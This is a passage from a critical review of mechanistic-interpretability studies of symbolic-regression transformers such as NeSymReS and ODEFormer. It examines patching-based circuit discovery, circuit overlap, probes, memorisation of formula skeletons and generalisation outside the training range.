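Van Breda and Acar recommend mean patching because it finds more correct circuits, usually smaller ones, with less computation. But their final test of each circuit used the same kind of replacement as the search that found it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested how robust circuits in image classifiers are to changes in the replacement values. Only 33 to 56 per cent of the circuits found with mean patching were robust, depending on the dataset. A similar check in NeSymReS would take little computation. It would activate only the sine circuit found with mean patching, give the other components their resample values, and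 test whether the decoder still writes sin.

### The count of 13

The published scores don't quite match the published definitions. For circuits found using accuracy as the metric, faithfulness requires every top-k accuracy to be within 0.10 of the full model's, in either direction. The log circuit in the table has a top-1 accuracy of 0.66 and a top-2 accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 for the full model. It should fail, but van Breda and Acar count it as correct. They seem to have rejected circuits only for doing worse than the model, which is also how the fitness formula in PATCHES works.

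The tan circuit in the table should also fail, since its top-1 accuracy is 0.12 below the model's. Conversely, van Breda and Acar reject a log circuit that meets their definitions for logit scores. Patching it out lowers the logit score to 0.05, under the limit of 0.25, but log remains in the top three for 53 per cent of expressions. They apparently judged every circuit's completeness by top-3 accuracy, whichever measure the search used. The same rule excludes one circuit for +.

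Applying the written definitions of faithfulness and completeness literally also gives 13 circuits, but only by coincidence: it removes one circuit each for log and tan and adds one each for log and +. Several of the others pass with a gap of exactly 0.10 after rounding. The number 13 is therefore a reasonable summary of how many circuits come close to the thresholds, but the margins are too small to put much weight on whether any single circuit passes.

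Log illustrates the problem better, because two very different circuits for it both count as correct. One is the circuit with a top-1 accuracy of 0.66. The other, which PATCHES found with logit scores as the measure, has a top-1 accuracy of 0.00 but passes because its average logit score is only 0.08 below the model's. Neither matches the model, which ranks log first about a third of the time. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a related problem in automated circuit discovery, where the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness even when both have the same size and come from the same method.

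The decoder still ranks the power token among its top three for every expression after mean patching of all 117 components, but never does after patching of only the 88 components in the circuit. If patching only removed information, patching more components could hardly restore the token's rank. The 29 components left active must be pushing the decoder towards other tokens, perhaps because real and average activations together form a combination that does not occur in normal use. The circuit's completeness score of 0.00 is therefore weak evidence that the circuit holds the information about powers.

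### Circuits that beat the full model

Van Breda and Acar also tested the circuits on formulas where the full model fails. For each circuit, they took 100 expressions for which the decoder had left the correct operator out of its top three, activated only the circuit, and counted how often the operator returned. The improvement ranged from zero for powers to 23.2 per cent. It was moderate for cos and tan and higher for log, exp and sin, on which the model is weaker. (A share of 100 expressions should be a whole number, so 23.2 may be an average over several runs.)

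They take this as further evidence that the circuits capture the intended behaviour. In their view, a circuit may be more specialised than the whole network and less disrupted by unrelated computation, a little like one expert in a mixture-of-experts model, where different subnetworks handle different inputs.

The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The full model scores zero on these expressions by construction, so changing the network can't lower the score, and the operator being tested is always the right answer. A circuit that ranked log second regardless of the data would recover every log expression without explaining how the encoder recognises a logarithm. The log circuit's high accuracy on ordinary test expressions could have the same cause. Running the circuit on data from formulas without a logarithm would settle this, but this control is missing for both the log and sine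 circuits.

It isn't unusual for a circuit to outperform the full model. Lan and colleagues found that GPT-2 small continued sequences of months better with only its numeral circuit active, scoring 113.5 per cent of the unaltered model's performance. They point out that some heads suppress particular outputs, so disabling those heads can help with one task and harm others. If some of NeSymReS's encoder heads carry evidence for x² or exp, patching them might make the model more likely to predict log in the same way.

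It would also help to activate random circuits of the same size in the NeSymReS recovery test and count how many failed expressions they recover. Lan and colleagues made a similar comparison in Llama-2-7B by disabling attention heads. Disabling the roughly 80 to 90 heads of a sequence circuit stopped the model from continuing 96 to 100 per cent of number sequences with fixed steps, such as "2 4 6", while disabling 100 random heads stopped it for only 3 to 28 per cent.

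### Shared components

The components in the circuits are spread fairly evenly over the encoder's layers. Only the MLP block of the pooling stage appears in every circuit, probably because all information about the data passes through it. Van Breda and Acar instead say that the block maps the final representation to token scores. This can't be literally right, because they searched only the encoder and the decoder produces the token scores.

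The circuits use the second attention step in each encoder block, where the data points attend to the inducing points' summary, more than the first. Van Breda and Acar attribute this to a residual connection that lets the data bypass the first step. This is plausible given the block's layout. The first step's output goes only to the second step, so a head in the first step can affect the formula only if a head in the second step passes its information on. Heads in the second step also receive the data points directly, so they can still process them when the first step is patched. The heavier use of the second step may therefore reflect the set encoder's wiring more than anything about mathematics.

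Circuits for the same operator share most of their components, regardless of which replacement or measure the search used. Circuits for different operators overlap less, and the circuit for log overlaps little with the others. Van Breda and Acar conclude that different operators have distinct circuits.

However, circuits this large would overlap considerably by chance. Random selections of 57 and 61 components from 117 would share about 57 × 61 / 117 ≈ 30 components, or roughly half of each circuit. For circuits of 63 and 77 components, the expected overlap is about 41, or two-thirds of the smaller circuit. This is probably why the larger circuits from resample patching overlap more. The log circuits from mean patching are the smallest, with 47 and 50 components, so their size may also explain some of their low overlap.

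The circuits for sin, cos and tan resemble each other no more than they resemble those for +, × or powers. This is surprising at first, because sin x and cos x differ only by a shift, so one would expect the encoder to detect their oscillation in much the same way. The difference between their circuits is not enough to conclude that the network has separate mechanisms for the two.

Evidence from language models suggests that overlap alone doesn't justify that conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models copy D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five models and found that circuits for rare and common tokens had different structures. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core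 shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of tokens gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different groups of components, and the tests distinguished them.

PATCHES may have picked different but equally good sets of components for sin and cos in NeSymReS. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* distinguishes ordinary non-uniqueness from a strong form, in which two faithful circuits for one task share few of their connections. Repeating PATCHES for sin with several random starts would show how much circuits for a single operator can differ. If two sin circuits differed as much as a sin circuit and a cos circuit, the difference between the sin and cos circuits would not be evidence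 that the model computes the two operators differently.

A more direct test is to run the cosine circuit on the sine expressions. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compared circuits for ten string-editing operations by the components they shared and by how well each circuit performed related operations. The two comparisons can give different results. In GPT-2 small, Lan and colleagues found that the circuit for number words contained all but one of the heads in the circuit for numerals. Yet the numeral circuit reached only 48 per cent of the model's performance on number words, while the number-word circuit reached 87 per cent on numerals.

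### Two families of formulas

Besides single operators, van Breda and Acar looked for circuits for two families of formulas that are common in physics and engineering. A monomial is a product of powers with a positive constant in front,

c · x₁^a₁ · x₂^a₂ · …,

and a posynomial is a sum of monomials. The period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), is a monomial in its length L and the gravitational acceleration g. Writing such formulas takes several tokens, so these circuits have to support more than one decision. Both come from mean patching with accuracy as the measure, and neither is among the 28.

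| Family | Components | Top-1, full model | Top-1, circuit | Top-3, circuit | Top-3 without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monomial | 69 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Posynomial | 55 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The monomial circuit meets the criteria. Van Breda and Acar found a total of five correct versions of it by swapping some of its heads for others. The posynomial circuit misses the top-1 accuracy threshold by 0.01.

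The circuit sizes are hard to reconcile with the idea that each component contributes a particular step. Posynomials include all monomials as well as sums of them, but their circuit is smaller. The monomial circuit also has far fewer components than the smallest circuit for powers, which has 88, although monomials often contain powers. The test expressions and baselines differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, circuit size evidently isn't a good measure of how much mathematics the encoder has to do. Van Breda and Acar also suspect that most of the differences between circuits come from the choice of replacement and measure.

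### Removing components one by one

Van Breda and Acar repeated 24 of the searches with iterative patching, which starts from the full encoder and removes components in a fixed order. Its circuits were larger than those from PATCHES in 22 cases, the same size in one, and one component smaller in the other, which was for sin with mean patching and accuracy as the measure. The circuits averaged 83 components with iterative patching and 66 with PATCHES.

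This is good evidence that PATCHES finds smaller circuits, though it also made far more attempts. It scored 10,000 sets of components per search, while iterative patching tests each remaining component only once per sweep. A fairer comparison would run iterative patching many times, with the components in a random order each time.

The claim that PATCHES circuits also generalise better has weaker support. Van Breda and Acar mention two circuits from iterative patching that fail on held-out expressions where the PATCHES versions pass. For sin with resample patching and logit scores, the outcome depends on a difference between 0.59 and 0.60. For log with mean patching and accuracy, the circuit from iterative patching has top-1 and top-2 accuracies of 0.24 and 0.47, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 for the full model and 0.66 and 1.00 for the PATCHES circuit. The rejected circuit is much closer to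 the full model, so it is the better match if the aim is to reproduce what the model does.

### Ranking components by their individual effects

Another way to build a circuit is to patch each component alone, rank the components by how much the target's logit changes, and restore them to a fully patched encoder in that order. For sin with mean patching, van Breda and Acar saw no improvement from restoring the first 50 components, and they needed almost the whole encoder to reach the thresholds. With resample patching, improvement started earlier, but the circuits were still large.

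Redundancy would explain this. If either of two pairs of heads can provide the evidence for an oscillation, all four heads have small individual effects and rank near the bottom. The program then restores them last, even though the decoder needs at least one of the pairs. A head's effect when the rest of the network is intact is a poor guide to whether it is needed when most of the network is patched.

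Van Breda and Acar call this method direct logit attribution, a name that usually refers to a different calculation. As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes it, direct logit attribution splits the logit of a token into contributions from the individual components. Leaving normalisation aside,

logit of token y = r_y · h = Σ_c r_y · o_c,

where h is the final vector in the residual stream, r_y is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, and o_c is what component c (or the initial embedding) added to h. Nothing is patched, and the contributions add up exactly.

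This calculation captures only a component's direct effect on the output. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), measuring effects that pass through later layers requires other methods, such as interventions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that applying the unembedding matrix to a component that works mainly through other components produces illusory interpretations. Encoder heads in NeSymReS have no direct effect, because their output reaches the token scores only through the decoder's cross-attention. The usual form of direct logit attribution therefore doesn't apply to them, and the ranking method's poor results are not evidence against it.

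This method patches a component and measures the change, which is an intervention, just like the patching in PATCHES, although the paper's abstract groups it with probes as mainly capturing correlation. The ranking fails because it ignores how components work together. The resulting circuits are not minimal, as Van Breda and Acar write, but they are faithful, contrary to the paper, because the program keeps adding components until they are.

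### Probes inside and outside the circuits

Van Breda and Acar tested whether components in an operator's circuit contain more information about that operator than components outside it. They sampled ten components from each circuit and ten from outside it. For each component, they trained ten probes to predict from its activations whether the formula contained the operator. The 1,000 examples were balanced, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

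Average accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.98 inside the circuits and between 0.88 and 0.97 or 0.98 outside them. It was higher inside the circuits in 17 of the 28 comparisons, lower in 3, and equal to two decimal places in the other 8. The difference was statistically significant only for the two log circuits from mean patching, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.029.

Even the result for log is weak. With 28 comparisons at the 5 per cent significance level, one would expect one or two significant results if there were no real differences. The two found here are also not independent, since both concern the same operator and their accuracies are almost identical.

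Van Breda and Acar describe the probes as measuring linearly decodable information. But each probe passes its input through a hidden layer of ten units with a ReLU, so it isn't linear. It could succeed by computing a nonlinear function that the encoder itself never computes. (The paper also gives the size of the probe's input as 64 numbers in one place and 192 in another.)

They conclude that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. This is surely right, but the comparison doesn't cleanly demonstrate it, because it treats components outside a circuit as unused. The 60 components outside the sine circuit do raise the logit score of sin, so high accuracy outside a circuit may come from components that contribute to the operator. A cleaner comparison would use components that appear in none of the circuits for that operator and have no measurable effect when patched.

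### Why the circuits are so large

A circuit of 50 or 90 components is hard to understand, but Van Breda and Acar think the encoder needs that many. They argue that the huge vocabularies of language models encourage sparse representations, while NeSymReS has only about 20 tokens and must encode complicated syntax, such as nested functions, with components that each serve several purposes. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by training a similar model with a larger vocabulary. It is also not obvious why a small vocabulary would force components to serve several purposes, since having fewer tokens leaves more room to represent each one.

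Their further claim that Lan and colleagues found circuits of similar density in language models doesn't match the published numbers. The three sequence circuits in GPT-2 small contain 13, 14 and 19 of its 144 attention heads. Even if each included all 12 MLP blocks, the largest would have 31 of 156 components, or 20 per cent. In Llama-2-7B, the circuits have 80 to 100 of 1,056 components, or less than 10 per cent. The studies use different thresholds, but this is hardly enough to explain the gap between 20 per cent and 40 or 78 per cent.

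One alternative is that mean patching removes too much. The average lacks even basic information, such as the number of variables and the general shape of the data, so the circuit must include the components that carry this information as well as those that detect the operator. If that were the main reason, circuits should be smaller when the replacement preserves the basic information. But with accuracy as the measure, the circuits for sin, cos, tan and log are larger with the single swap (69 to 79 components) than with mean patching (50 to 65). However, the swap also replaces evidence for sin with evidence for cos, so the active components have to outweigh the patched ones, which may take more of them.

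The search may also be responsible for the size of the circuits. PATCHES starts with numbers around 0.5 for every component, so its first candidates contain about half of the encoder, or 58 components. Of the 28 final circuits, 21 have more than 58 components, and the smallest has 47. The search may never have explored small circuits properly, and it stopped too early for sin. Starting with numbers near 0.9, so that most candidates contain few components, would show whether much smaller circuits exist.

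Another possibility, which Lan and colleagues suggest for their own large circuits in Llama-2-7B, is that the circuits contain backups. They had to disable 40 to 80 heads before the model could no longer continue a simple sequence such as "1 2 3" for most prompts. A strictly minimal circuit shouldn't contain an unnecessary backup, but without separate scores for minimality, it remains possible that some components are redundant.

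### From a list of components to a mechanism

A list of 57 heads and MLP blocks does not show what each one computes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that matching outputs on an input are very weak evidence that a circuit and the full model use similar algorithms.

Lan and colleagues assigned roles to individual components of GPT-2 small. To study one early head, they used a prompt with months in the correct order and numerals in random order. The months attended to one another and the numerals did not, so the head seems to detect members of an ordered sequence, not just similar words. A later head turned numerals into their successors 87 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 3 per cent over all heads. Using the logit lens, they found that the step from the last member of the sequence to the next happened at the MLP block of layer 9 in nearly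 every sample.

Because researchers control the data in symbolic regression, they could run even sharper experiments of this kind. To test a head in the sine circuit, a researcher could change the sine's period while keeping its amplitude and the input points fixed, then change the amplitude while keeping the period fixed. A head that measures the period should respond only to the first change, and a head that finds extreme values should respond to both. Van Breda and Acar report no such experiments, so none of the components in their circuits has a known role.

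It would also help to know whether each circuit is specific to its operator. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds measures of task specificity to the standard tests of circuits. One could patch out the sine circuit in NeSymReS, leaving intact the pooling-stage MLP block that all the circuits share, and check whether the decoder still writes + and exp correctly.

The circuits also don't specify the connections between components. When van Breda and Acar keep a head in a circuit, they keep every route by which its output can reach later components. Makou and colleagues found that, in their language models, this kind of test can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than a test that keeps only the selected connections. Lan and colleagues traced connections in GPT-2 small by patching the effect of one component on another and keeping only the connections the task required. Doing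 the same for the 57 components of the sine circuit would show which heads exchange information about the data and in what order, and might show that many of them work independently.

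## What errors and unfamiliar formulas reveal about the mechanism

A network that works out formulas by a general procedure should fail on different data from one that recognises familiar functions. For example, a network that recovers x1 + sin(x2) by isolating the effect of x1 and then examining the remainder should do just as well when the inputs lie between 50 and 60, or when the training formulas never combined a sum with a sine. A recogniser should have trouble in both cases, even with clean data. A network that searches internally might struggle with long formulas, but its wrong answers should fit the data, since it would have rejected candidates that didn't.

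### Where NeSymReS goes wrong

In van Breda and Acar's tests, NeSymReS recovered 61.3 per cent of 10,000 formulas without constants and 42.9 per cent of 1,000 formulas with them. Most failures on the first set produced no usable expression (31.8 per cent of all cases), apparently because the decoder wrote nothing or broke the rules of prefix notation. About 7 per cent of cases ended in a valid but wrong formula, so the model's valid expressions were right about nine times in ten. With constants, they were right about seven times in ten.

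Logarithms account for many of the empty answers. The log operator appears 56 times in the 6,125 recovered formulas and 1,676 times in the roughly 3,200 that produced nothing usable. None of the three mechanisms obviously predicts an empty answer. The cause may simply be that the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. If the test program passed undefined values to the encoder, attention could spread them to every position. Testing only logarithms whose argument is always positive would check this. Undefined values probably don't explain all the failures, because the decoder ranks log first only about a third of the time even in formulas it recovers.

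The valid but wrong answers are more informative. NeSymReS often adds constants that the formula doesn't need. For −sin(x2) + tan(x1²), it wrote −sin(c·x2) + tan(x1²), which is correct if c = 1. Replacing surplus constants with 0 or 1 corrected another 2.7 per cent of the formulas, and the 61.3 per cent includes these. A network that had measured the coefficient of x2 precisely would not need the c, so this error fits a network that identifies a family of functions and leaves the constants to BFGS. But a procedure that measured the coefficient imprecisely would produce the same error.

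The model's correct answers average 5.7 tokens and its wrong ones 11.2. Van Breda and Acar take this as a sign that the model writes too much when it is uncertain. But the target formulas it gets wrong are also longer, which must explain part of the gap.

### The same formulas over a different range

Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, kept the formulas fixed and changed the inputs. They took 144 formulas from SRBench, a standard benchmark, and sampled 255 points for each from a model's training range, from a smaller region inside it, or from a region entirely outside it. For NeSymReS, the training range is −10 to 10 for each variable. They also trained their own model, which has the same architecture as the end-to-end model but uses BFGS to fit the constants. PySR, a genetic programming system with no pretraining, served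 as a control. The table gives the percentage of formulas recovered.

| Method | Training range | Smaller region inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31 | 24 | 4 |
| SymFormer | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Voigt and colleagues' model | 35 | 37 | 9 |
| The same, with rescaled inputs | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| PySR | 45 | 44 | 40 |

PySR's results show that the data outside the training range still contain most of the information needed to find the formulas. The fall from 31 to 4 per cent is therefore mainly a failure of NeSymReS, and it is evidence against the model having learned a general procedure that works at any scale. When Voigt and colleagues slightly shifted or stretched the input range, NeSymReS and SymFormer stopped recovering even a formula as familiar as y = x².

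They conclude that the transformers match data against memorised "snapshots" of functions and that numerical range is not the problem, but results from their own model suggest otherwise. When they standardised its inputs before training and testing, it recovered 23 per cent of the formulas both inside and outside the range. This lowered performance inside the range but removed the collapse outside it. Much of the original failure may therefore happen at the first step, when the network receives numbers it has rarely or never seen, and even a sound procedure would fail if its input were garbled there. NeSymReS also uses a 16-bit encoding that can't store values above 65,504, and the product of three inputs of 50 is already 125,000.

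The end-to-end model recovered none of the formulas in any range, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. For the force on a charge, F = qE, it produced 0.998qE inside its range and 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E outside it. The second answer counts as a failure because of the two small extra terms, even though the model had clearly identified the product qE.

A good fit is also poor evidence of what the encoder has computed about a function. Voigt and colleagues took the expression that the end-to-end model had written for one two-variable physics formula, kept its form, and refitted its 12 constants to each of the other 13 formulas in the set. The average R² was 0.989, while a quadratic with six constants reached 0.981. The model can therefore get a high R² by writing an expression flexible enough to fit many different formulas.

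### Could the model have memorised the answers?

Kamienny and colleagues argue that the end-to-end model can't simply be memorising, because there are so many possible skeletons and the constants are so varied that it almost never sees the same function twice in training. This rules out a lookup table of complete functions. But sin(2.1x) and sin(2.2x) are different functions with the same skeleton, sin(c·x), and a network that had memorised that skeleton could handle both. The argument is stronger for long formulas, whose skeletons are also unlikely to recur.

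In *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?*, Shun Sato and Issei Sato tested directly whether a model copies skeletons from its training data. They trained a NeSymReS model on 100,000 expressions containing only addition, subtraction, sin, cos, tan and exp, with up to five variables. They chose these operators so that expressions with different skeletons could never be the same function. The test set contained 150 expressions whose skeletons were absent from the training data, so copying a training expression could never give the right answer. After 1,000 passes through the training data, over 97 per cent of the model's outputs on this set were copies of training expressions. Its formulas also fitted the data much worse on this set than on a comparison set that could include familiar skeletons.

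Training for a thousand passes through a small dataset encourages memorisation. In their more realistic second experiment, Sato and Sato trained *transformer4sr*, a similar model, on up to 1.5 million expressions with ten operators and tested it on 300 unseen ones. Fewer than 6 per cent of its outputs had a new structure. Enlarging the training set helped at first, but the benefit levelled off.

These results are evidence against the hypothesis that the decoder freely assembles each formula from parts. They also cast some doubt on the idea that the model searches internally, since a search that could combine operators freely should have found formulas that fit better than the copies.

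The results of Voigt and colleagues give evidence both for and against memorisation. They tested their own model on 119 formulas from the Feynman physics lectures, about 51 per cent of which were in its training data. The model recovered about half of the 119, and 82.6 per cent of the recovered formulas were in the training data. That works out to roughly 80 per cent of the formulas in the training data and 17 per cent of the rest. They attribute the model's successes on formulas in the training data to memorisation.

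But familiarity isn't the only difference between the two groups. The physics formulas missing from the training set are probably also longer and harder, because that set came from a systematic enumeration of small expressions. A fairer comparison uses synthetic expressions from the same generator. On these, the model recovered 15 per cent of the expressions it had trained on and 13 per cent of those held out. Such a small gap is hard to explain if the model works mainly by recall. The held-out rate is also more than twice the rate of new structures in *transformer4sr*. The two studies define a new expression differently, but this model's larger training set, with 16 million distinct expressions, may also have helped.

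*TSGP-2* (2026), a paper on a model-based form of genetic programming, summarizes this literature by calling pretrained models inaccurate on problems outside their training set, which the held-out results suggest is too strong. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, concludes that tests should include both unfamiliar input ranges and formulas absent from training.

Sato and Sato also found that a transformer can write new structures with help. They trained a version of NeSymReS that accepts fragments of formulas as hints, then repeatedly gave it fragments from its own best earlier attempts. It produced far more new expressions, and some fitted the data well. A tree search that checks possible continuations against the data also produced many new expressions, but hardly any fitted. The decoder can therefore write unfamiliar formulas, but the model seems to lack a reliable connection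 between the data and the right one.

### A theoretical limit on checking the fit

Sato and Sato also prove a limit on what a transformer can compute when it chooses a token. Suppose the decoder has written +, x1, sin and only the last token is missing. The best choice is the variable that makes the finished formula fit the data most closely. They call finding this variable the last-token prediction problem, and it is much easier than finding a whole formula because there are only a few candidates.

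The theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers, width that grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, and numerical precision that grows at most logarithmically with the input length. For any such number of layers and width, there is some formula length at which no transformer of that size can always solve the problem. The proof assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of computational problems, are different, as is generally conjectured. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and earlier work showed that transformers of this kind can solve only problems in TC⁰. Choosing the last token is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, where the number of circuit layers may grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. Intuitively, checking the fit means evaluating the formula, and a deeply nested formula needs more successive steps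 than a fixed number of layers can provide.

This result rules out an internal search that checks candidates exactly for formulas of any length. Sato and Sato illustrate it with x1² + sin(x2) + …, and suggest that a transformer can't work out which variable should come next. The theorem doesn't support that, because it guarantees failure only at some sufficiently large length. NeSymReS trained on fairly short expressions, and the proof doesn't rule out that its decoder can evaluate those.

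### Steep curves in ODEFormer

In the exploratory project on ODEFormer, the model's equations stopped reproducing sigmoid curves as the researchers made the curves steeper. For one fairly steep curve, the predicted trajectory kept some features of a sigmoid but no longer looked much like one. For a much steeper curve, the prediction failed completely and the attention maps showed only noise. The researchers concluded that the model can't handle quick, non-periodic transitions.

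A procedure based on derivatives would probably fail here too, so this failure is not good evidence that the model works by recognising familiar shapes. For the logistic equation ẋ = Ax(1 − x), the curve climbs from 1 to 99 per cent of its final level in about 9.2/A. Once that time is shorter than the gap between observations, the data consist of two flat stretches with at most one point in between, and no method could determine A accurately. The noisy attention maps don't distinguish between the two mechanisms either, since heads that follow slopes and heads that respond to familiar shapes would both have little information to use.

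Adding observations inside the transition would distinguish between the two explanations, and this is easy because ODEFormer accepts irregular times. A derivative-based procedure should recover once it has enough points on the slope, while a recogniser trained on few such steep curves should still fail.

Some of ODEFormer's wrong equations may also be reasonable answers, since a single trajectory can't always determine the equation, as *Predicting symbolic ODEs from multiple trajectories* points out.

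*Foundation Inference Models for Ordinary Differential Equations* (Hübers, Mauel and colleagues, 2026) presents FIM-ODE, a newer transformer than ODEFormer. Given a trajectory and a position x, it predicts the rate of change ẋ there without writing a formula. Its input explicitly includes the difference between successive observations and the time between them, so it doesn't have to compute these ingredients of a derivative itself. It has about a tenth of ODEFormer's parameters and was trained on 600,000 polynomial systems, whereas ODEFormer was trained on roughly 50 million systems of more varied kinds.

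On 61 systems from ODEBench, FIM-ODE reproduced 84.4 per cent of the clean trajectories with an R² above 0.9, compared with 63.1 per cent for ODEFormer. From new starting points, the scores fell to 29.5 and 27.9 per cent, a difference of two trajectories out of 122. When half of the observations were missing and the rest had 3 per cent noise, ODEFormer scored higher from new starting points, with 32.8 per cent compared with 27.0 per cent for FIM-ODE.

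The large gap in reproducing trajectories would make sense if ODEFormer extracts slopes poorly. But FIM-ODE also has an easier task, because it can follow the data locally without finding one expression that holds everywhere. Measuring how much the differences in FIM-ODE's input matter would require a version of FIM-ODE without them or a version of ODEFormer with them.

The individual errors reflect the same trade-off. For a frictionless pendulum, whose equation contains a sine, ODEFormer correctly predicted closed orbits around the resting position and unstable balance points at the top. FIM-ODE, which had never trained on a sine, turned the orbits into slow outward spirals. For a model of a chemical reaction, ODEFormer placed an equilibrium in nearly the right position but made it stable when it should have been unstable, while FIM-ODE got the stability right. Hübers and colleagues explain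 that a formula also predicts behavior in regions where there were no data. This is true however the network arrived at the formula, so these errors are better evidence about ODEFormer's output format than about its internal algorithm.

### Wrong answers that are nearly right

A transformer can give a wrong answer without relying on recall, as an earlier study by François Charton (2022) shows. Charton trained transformers on matrix problems, such as finding eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and examined their wrong answers. Many kept mathematical properties of the correct solution, such as the right eigenvalues or eigenvectors of length 1. Because the matrices were random, the networks could hardly have copied these eigenvalues from a memorised example, so they had evidently learned part of the computation.

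The equivalent test for symbolic regression would compare each wrong formula with the true one on properties such as period, symmetry and growth. It would be less decisive than the test for matrices, because a network that picks the closest familiar skeleton would also preserve many of these properties.

It is similarly unclear how the network selects which skeleton to copy. It might measure the effect of x1 and the period of the remainder, then use both to select a known skeleton, or it might go directly from the overall shape of the data to the skeleton. Either method would produce the copies that Sato and Sato counted, and either could fail outside the training range.

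Scoring single tokens would reveal more than scoring whole formulas. A researcher could give the decoder the correct beginning of an unseen formula and check whether it ranks the correct next operator highest, then change the data so that a different operator is correct. If the decoder's top choice changed to match the new data, recall of whole skeletons couldn't explain it, because no training formula would contain the complete answer.
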